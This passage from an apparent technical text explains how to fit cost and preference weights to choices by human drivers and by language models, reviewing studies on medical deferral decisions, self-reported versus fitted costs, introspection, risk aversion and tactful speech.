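Morales and Ferreri (2026), in *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, ran a stricter test. Ten pairs of people drove powered chairs side by side along office corridors while talking, for a total of 409 minutes. The researchers drew only 900 samples from these drives, which greatly reduces the dependence between samples, and fitted non-negative weights with a small quadratic penalty. They then refitted the weights ten times, each time leaving out one pair and testing on it. The log-likelihood per choice was −3.360 on the left-out pairs, compared with −3.346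 when they fitted all the pairs together. Equal weights gave −3.786 and random choice gave −4.774. The fitted weights thus predicted new people's choices almost as well as those of the people they were fitted to, though they gave the driver's actual choice a typical probability of only 3.5 percent, against 0.8 percent for random choice.

Morales and Ferreri changed several fitted weights before using them in a planner, because weights that predict single choices well can still cause problems that build up over a run, such as the two vehicles swapping sides or spinning in place. Even with these changes, the simulated pair matched the drivers' average speed but not their formation. Real pairs switched every few seconds between riding close together on a diagonal, about 0.65 metres apart sideways, and riding abreast at about 1.41 metres. The cost function is lowest at a single separation, so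 the simulated pair settled at about 1.16 metres.

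## Fitted cost weights of language models

The method needs only a record of choices and the features of the available actions, so it can be applied to a language model as well as to a driver. Language models are also easier to experiment on, because an observer can repeat a choice with one sentence of the prompt changed, ask the model for a probability in a separate conversation and, for some models, read the choice probabilities directly.

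### Diagnose, rule out or defer

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, fitted costs to the medical decisions of DeepSeek-R1 (released in January 2025), Llama 4 Scout (April 2025) and GPT-5 (August 2025). They ran GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning settings. Each prompt described a patient and asked about one of four conditions: structural heart disease, diabetes or prediabetes, fever in a child, or colic in a crying infant. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model for the probability r that the patient had the condition.

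A false positive, which diagnoses a healthy patient as ill, costs c_FP. A false negative, which misses an illness, costs c_FN. Deferring costs c_defer, and correct decisions cost nothing. The model doesn't know whether the patient is ill, so each action has an expected cost:

| Action | Feature for c_FP | Feature for c_FN | Feature for c_defer | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose | 1 − r | 0 | 0 | (1 − r)·c_FP |
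| Rule out | 0 | r | 0 | r·c_FN |
| Defer | 0 | 0 | 1 | c_defer |

Once the model has stated r, the features are known numbers and every cost is linear in the three weights. The action set and the scale are also fixed, so the theorem applies and the log-likelihood is concave. The data identify all three weights if the record contains at least two different values of r. Yamin and colleagues found the maximum with L-BFGS-B and reported only the ratios c_FN/c_FP and c_defer/c_FP, because the weights absorb the scale.

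The ratios determine where the lowest-cost action changes. Suppose that c_FP, c_FN and c_defer are 5, 20 and 2, so the ratios are 4 and 0.4. Ruling out the illness is cheapest when r is below c_defer/c_FN = 0.1, diagnosing it is cheapest when r is above 1 − c_defer/c_FP = 0.6, and deferring is cheapest in between. The softmax rule gives these probabilities:

| r | P(diagnose) | P(rule out) | P(defer) |
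|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.27 |

### Fitted costs and self-reported costs

Yamin and colleagues measured consistency by counting how often a model's decision was the lowest-cost action under its fitted costs. They did the same with costs the model reported when asked, either for the condition in general or for each patient. The table gives the percentage of matching decisions. In the last three columns, the decision prompt also contained the model's own stated probability, a reference probability computed from patient data or expert-built models, or a cost function to follow.

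| Model | Self-reported, general | Self-reported, per patient | Fitted, baseline prompt | Fitted, own probability | Fitted, reference probability | Fitted, cost function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 High | 58.0 | 57.9 | 74.6 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5 Minimal | 24.2 | 28.0 | 82.2 | 86.9 | 89.8 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2 | 32.4 | 73.1 | 94.5 | 98.8 | 73.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8 | 60.4 | 61.3 | 85.0 | 90.6 | 76.7 |

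With the baseline prompt, the fitted costs matched 61 to 82 percent of decisions, compared with 24 to 60 percent for the self-reported costs. The match for the fitted costs could be this far below 100 percent even if a model followed the softmax rule exactly. In the invented example above, a chooser following the rule would take the lowest-cost action only 72, 81 and 73 percent of the time at the three values of r.

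If a model always makes the lowest-cost decision, its record is separated, and the data determine the cost ratios only within a range. This happened with GPT-5 High when the prompt contained the model's own probability.

Fitted costs also do not match more decisions in every case, although they do in total. The costs that Llama 4 Scout reported for each patient matched more decisions than the fitted costs did in three of the four domains. For heart disease, the reported costs matched 68.0 percent of decisions and the fitted costs matched 49.5 percent. This can happen because maximum likelihood does not maximise the number of matches.

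Yamin and colleagues conclude that models often fail to describe the costs behind their decisions, especially by exaggerating the ratio of c_FN to c_FP. But their prompts asked what the relative costs "should be", so the experiment shows a gap between the costs a model recommends and those that fit its decisions. A doctor could honestly recommend one set of costs and act on another, so only part of that gap may come from poor self-knowledge.

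### Prompting with a cost function

To test whether users can change the costs, the researchers put specific values of c_FP, c_FN and c_defer in the prompt and refitted the weights to the new decisions. They measured progress towards the target ratio on a logarithmic scale, so a refitted ratio of 2 is halfway from a baseline of 1 to a target of 4.

The ratios usually moved toward the target, but by very uneven amounts. GPT-5 High was the most likely to land close to it, moving between 80 and 120 percent of the way from its baseline. GPT-5 Minimal was the most likely to stop short, and Llama 4 Scout was the most likely to overshoot. Ratios moved away from the target in 12.5 percent of settings for GPT-5 High and 25 percent for GPT-5 Minimal, and most often for DeepSeek-R1. c_FN/c_FP moved away more often than c_defer/c_FP.

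### Predicting the gain from a prompt

If the fitted costs describe how a model decides, they should help to predict how much a new prompt will improve its decisions. Yamin and colleagues computed a predicted gain in three steps:

1. Find the lowest-cost decision for each patient under the baseline fitted costs and the model's stated probabilities.
2. Replace the costs or the probabilities and find the lowest-cost decisions again.
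3. Add up the losses from both sets of decisions, using the target costs and the patients' true conditions, and take the percentage reduction.

The realised gain is a percentage calculated in the same way from the model's actual decisions before and after the new prompt. The researchers then compared predicted and realised gains across models, domains and target costs.

| Content of the new prompt | Replacement in step 2 | Correlation |
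|---|---|---|
| Cost function | Costs from the prompt | 0.56 |
| Cost function | Costs refitted after the prompt | 0.91 |
| Reference probability | Reference probabilities | −0.26 |
| Reference probability | Reference probabilities and costs refitted after the prompt | 0.75 |

The correlation of 0.56 means that models whose fitted costs were further from the target, in ways that affected the outcome, tended to gain more from a prompt that stated the target. The prediction is only moderately accurate because it assumes that the model adopts the new costs completely. Using the costs that the model seemed to adopt raises the correlation to 0.91. This higher correlation shows that a change in three weights, with the stated probabilities held fixed, summarises most of the prompt's effect. It isn't a forecast, because the refitted costs come from the same decisions whose gain they predict.

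The weak negative correlation of −0.26 shows that giving a model better probabilities also changes its decision rule. The models deferred less when given the probabilities, so the fitted cost of deferring rose relative to the cost of errors. For a model that almost always defers, the baseline costs predict almost no gain from better probabilities, because deferring still has the lowest expected cost. In practice, such a model may start making diagnoses once the prompt contains a number, and its losses can change a great deal. Allowing the costs to change along with the probabilities raises the correlation to 0.75.

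### Near-constant deferral

With the baseline prompt, some models deferred for nearly every patient in some domains, and the fitted ratio c_defer/c_FP was close to zero. Such records give little information about the other costs. Suppose a model defers for every patient and its stated probabilities range from 0.1 to 0.8. Deferring always has the lowest expected cost if c_defer is less than 0.1·c_FN and less than 0.2·c_FP. Any ratio of c_FN to c_FP can satisfy both conditions, so the observer learns nothing about how the model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm.

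A model that always defers also makes a high consistency score easy to achieve, because any costs that make deferring the lowest-cost option for everyone match all of its decisions. A demanding benchmark for the fitted costs would therefore be the share of decisions that match the model's most common one.

The wording of the prompt may contribute to the problem. The model was asked whether it could make a decision, and a "no" might reflect weak evidence or a trained habit of caution rather than a comparison of costs. The model was also asked which answer it would give if it had to decide. These forced answers could be fitted as a choice between two actions, with log-odds r·c_FN − (1 − r)·c_FP in favour of diagnosing. The fit would give information about c_FN/c_FP even for a model that always defers, provided the observer assumes that the same costs apply when deferring is not allowed.

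### The stated probabilities

The features depend on r, which the observer knows only because the model stated it. Suppose a model is indifferent between diagnosing and ruling out when its stated probability is 0.2. The implied c_FN/c_FP is 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the decision reflects a belief of one third instead, the ratio is only 2.

The observer could try to estimate the beliefs from the choices too, but the expected cost r·c_FN would then be a product of two unknowns, and the log-likelihood would no longer be jointly concave in them. Beliefs and costs would also be hard to tell apart. Helzner points out that choices depend on beliefs and utilities only through expected utility, so a change in one can largely offset a change in the other. Asking the model for the probability avoids both problems if its answer is close to the belief behind its decision.

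Yamin and colleagues checked this assumption in four ways:

- They added random noise to the stated probabilities. Noise that shifted them by about 10 percent on average changed the baseline cost ratios by at most 1 to 2.5 percent.
- They replaced each probability with the average of five answers, which changed the ratios by less than 2 percent.
- They asked for the probability with a cost function in the prompt. The typical change in the fitted c_FN/c_FP was 0.12 to 0.20 for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 but 0.59 for Llama 4 Scout.
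- They tested whether the patient's true condition helped to predict the decision after accounting for the stated probability. If it does, the decision reflects information that the stated probability leaves out. Their standard question did better on this test than the question with a cost function for every model except Llama 4 Scout.

The first two checks concern random error. They would not reveal that a model consistently understates its beliefs, because the average of five understated answers is also understated.

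Giving each action its own constant cost, with one constant set to zero, would protect c_FN/c_FP against one kind of consistent error, in which the belief behind the decision is a straight-line function of r. As r rises, the cost of diagnosing then falls at a rate proportional to c_FP and the cost of ruling out rises at a rate proportional to c_FN, so the ratio of the second rate to the first still equals c_FN/c_FP. The log-likelihood would remain concave, but the cost of deferring would no longer be identified because the constants would absorb it.

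### Fitting probabilities instead of choices

An observer who has access to a model's output probabilities doesn't need to sample its choices. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used this approach to test whether models can report preferences they have learned. They trained Qwen3 models, released in 2025, to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters. Each character had randomly generated weights on five attributes, such as the price and noise of a washing machine. The training data contained the characters' choices but never stated the weights.

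To recover the learned weights, the researchers gave a model 16 choices between two options for each character and recorded the probability π that it assigned to option A. They entered each trial in an ordinary logistic regression twice, once as a choice of A with weight π and once as a choice of B with weight 1 − π. Let d be the attributes of A minus those of B, and let w be the weights, now measuring attraction instead of cost. The trial contributes

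π log P(A) + (1 − π) log P(B) = π w·d − log(1 + exp(w·d)).

The log-likelihood stays concave with these "soft labels" because its first term is linear in w and its second is minus a log-sum-exp. The probability π affects only the linear term, where it replaces the 0 or 1 of an observed choice with the average of infinitely many repeated choices.

Soft labels also prevent separation, because each trial counts partly toward each choice. If every π lies strictly between 0 and 1 and the differences d span the weight space, the maximum is finite and unique without a penalty. Atkinson and colleagues still added a quadratic penalty, equivalent to λ = 1 in the earlier notation. They compared weights by correlation, which does not change if the penalty shrinks every weight by the same factor.

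Sixteen trials can be enough to fit five weights because the sampling noise has been removed. If the model's log-odds were exactly linear in the attributes, five trials with linearly independent attribute differences would determine the weights exactly, apart from the effect of the penalty. In practice the log-odds are only approximately linear, and the remaining error depends on which trials the observer chose.

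In the largest model (32 billion parameters), the fitted weights correlated at 0.82 with the characters' true weights after 1,000 training steps, but at about 0.25 with the model's self-reported weights. After 3,000 steps these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, though the researchers had never trained the model to report its weights. Smaller models also learned to choose well but did not learn to report their weights accurately. So a language model can choose consistently according to a set of weights without being able to state them. This supports how Yamin and colleagues interpret the mismatched self-reports in their own study, although their prompts allow another explanation.

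### A language model's own softmax

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It gives each possible token i a score uᵢ, called a logit, and selects token i with probability proportional to exp(uᵢ/τ), where τ is the temperature. Buchanan and Foster point out that this is a random utility model with Gumbel noise of scale τ. If the model has to answer "A" or "B", its output probabilities are choice probabilities, and the observer knows the noise scale τ.

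The equivalence holds for any scores, so it can't show that a model has preferences. A model that scored portfolios by the number of vowels in their descriptions would also satisfy it. The substantive assumption is that the difference between two scores depends on the features in the same linear way in every prompt. Buchanan and Foster tested this with choices between portfolios, using twelve models available in June 2026, ranging from older ones such as GPT-4o (2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026).

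For seven models with public weights, the scores were read directly and their differences fitted by linear regression. Expected return and risk explained 89 to 98 percent of the variation. For the other five, the fit used maximum likelihood on repeated sampled choices. All twelve models were risk-averse, and the fitted risk aversion ρ varied nearly fourfold among them.

Small changes in presentation could affect ρ more than the choice of model. The table gives ρ for three models when the prompt described the same kinds of portfolios in ordinary sentences, in a compact list and in reworded sentences.

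| Model | Original sentences | Compact list | Reworded sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |

The order of the options mattered too. When one portfolio was clearly better, the models with public weights always chose it, whichever label it had. When the two portfolios were about equally good, these models picked the same position in both orders 42 percent of the time. Buchanan and Foster removed the average effect by presenting each pair in both orders. Without this step, an observer could misread a preference for the first option as a preference about risk.

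Within a single prompt, the output softmax satisfies Luce's condition automatically, but adding a third portfolio changes the prompt and may change every score. Buchanan and Foster added a portfolio worse than both of the others and measured how much the odds between the original two changed. Their index is 1 if the odds stay the same. It averaged 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B, a change in the odds of about 17 percent, and 0.12 for Gemma 4, a change by a factor of about 15. Gemma 4 had the least stable odds across menus, although its value of ρ was among the most stable across wordings.

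The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a target level of risk aversion, then estimated that level from new portfolios. For targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. The researchers write that both targets lie within the 95 percent confidence intervals, but both fall outside the intervals implied by the paper's standard errors of 0.000003 and 0.000017. The estimates are still close enough to show that the method can recover a preference produced by training.

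### A model of polite speech

In some theories of choice, the unknown parameters are inside the features. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses such a theory to study tact. In a typical prompt, someone asks a speaker for an opinion on a cake that the speaker privately rates from one to five stars. The language model selects one of eight replies, such as "not amazing". The researchers tested models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released in 2024 and 2025, as well as smaller open models during training.

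The theory, which cognitive scientists developed for people, gives the speaker three aims: to inform the listener, to please the listener and to appear to strike a certain balance between honesty and kindness. The probability of a reply is proportional to

exp(α(ω₁ × information + ω₂ × kindness + ω₃ × appearance)),

where α is the scale and the three ω are weights. This looks like the softmax model with three features, but their values are not known in advance. They depend on what a listener would infer from the reply, and the listener reasons about a simpler speaker who also follows a softmax rule. That inner rule contains α and another unknown, φ, which is the balance that the speaker wants to project. The log-probability is therefore not linear minus log-sum-exp in all the unknowns together, and the theorem does not apply.

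Murthy and colleagues estimated the parameters by Bayesian sampling, which explores the range of plausible values and does not require concavity. They caution that their sampling may not always give stable, unbiased results when computing resources are limited. One could also use the grid search described earlier, over α and φ, because the three features are known numbers once those two are fixed.

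The estimates changed in the expected directions when the prompt asked for accurate or for kind feedback, and they changed more than people's do. Allowing a little reasoning moved φ, which ranges from 0 to 1, by 0.23 towards projecting honesty. On held-out data, the predictions had an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly drawn parameters. Random parameters are a weak benchmark. Beating them shows that the fitted values are informative, but not that this theory describes language models better than a simpler one would. The researchers note that the three human aims may not best describe what drives a language model.

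### Whether the weights are goals

A fitted c_FN/c_FP of 4 may reflect a value that the model holds. Some evidence supports this reading. The weights predict part of the effect of new instructions, and when researchers train a model to have known preferences, the fit recovers them. We would expect both results if a goal governed the model's choices in this simple way.

Mechanisms other than comparing the costs of errors could produce the same choices. A model that had memorised rules such as "defer unless the prompt contains a probability" would also receive fitted costs, although it never compared the costs of errors. Yamin and colleagues state that their technique describes observable behaviour and not the internal mechanisms behind it. Helzner similarly measures how well choices conform to a standard "without attributing to the agent any particular internal computation".

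The variation in the weights is evidence against a single stable goal. Adding a probability to the prompt should change a model's assessment of the patient, not the weight it gives to a missed illness, yet the fitted costs changed. Listing portfolios in a table should not change attitudes to risk. Someone who interprets the weights as a goal could answer that people's fitted weights also depend on wording, and that the more stable models may have more nearly fixed preferences. But the observer would still have to show that each model's weights are stable by changing the prompt and refitting.

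Models with nearly the same fitted weights can produce their choices in different parts of the network, which logistic regression on the choices would not reveal. Atkinson and colleagues built 32 pairs of models that chose well for the same characters. In each pair, one model reported its weights accurately and the other did not. They estimated how much each part of the newly trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting. In the accurate models, both tasks relied most on layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, reporting also relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49. The similarity between the contributions to choosing and to reporting averaged 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, although the groups overlapped.

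A hospital that plans to use one model with one fixed prompt can treat the fitted costs as a compact description of the model's decisions, and check whether they give missed illnesses less weight than the doctors would. Using the same costs for another disease or prompt requires evidence that they predict the model's decisions there too. One direct test is to fit the weights to decisions about the heart patients and use them to predict decisions about diabetes.
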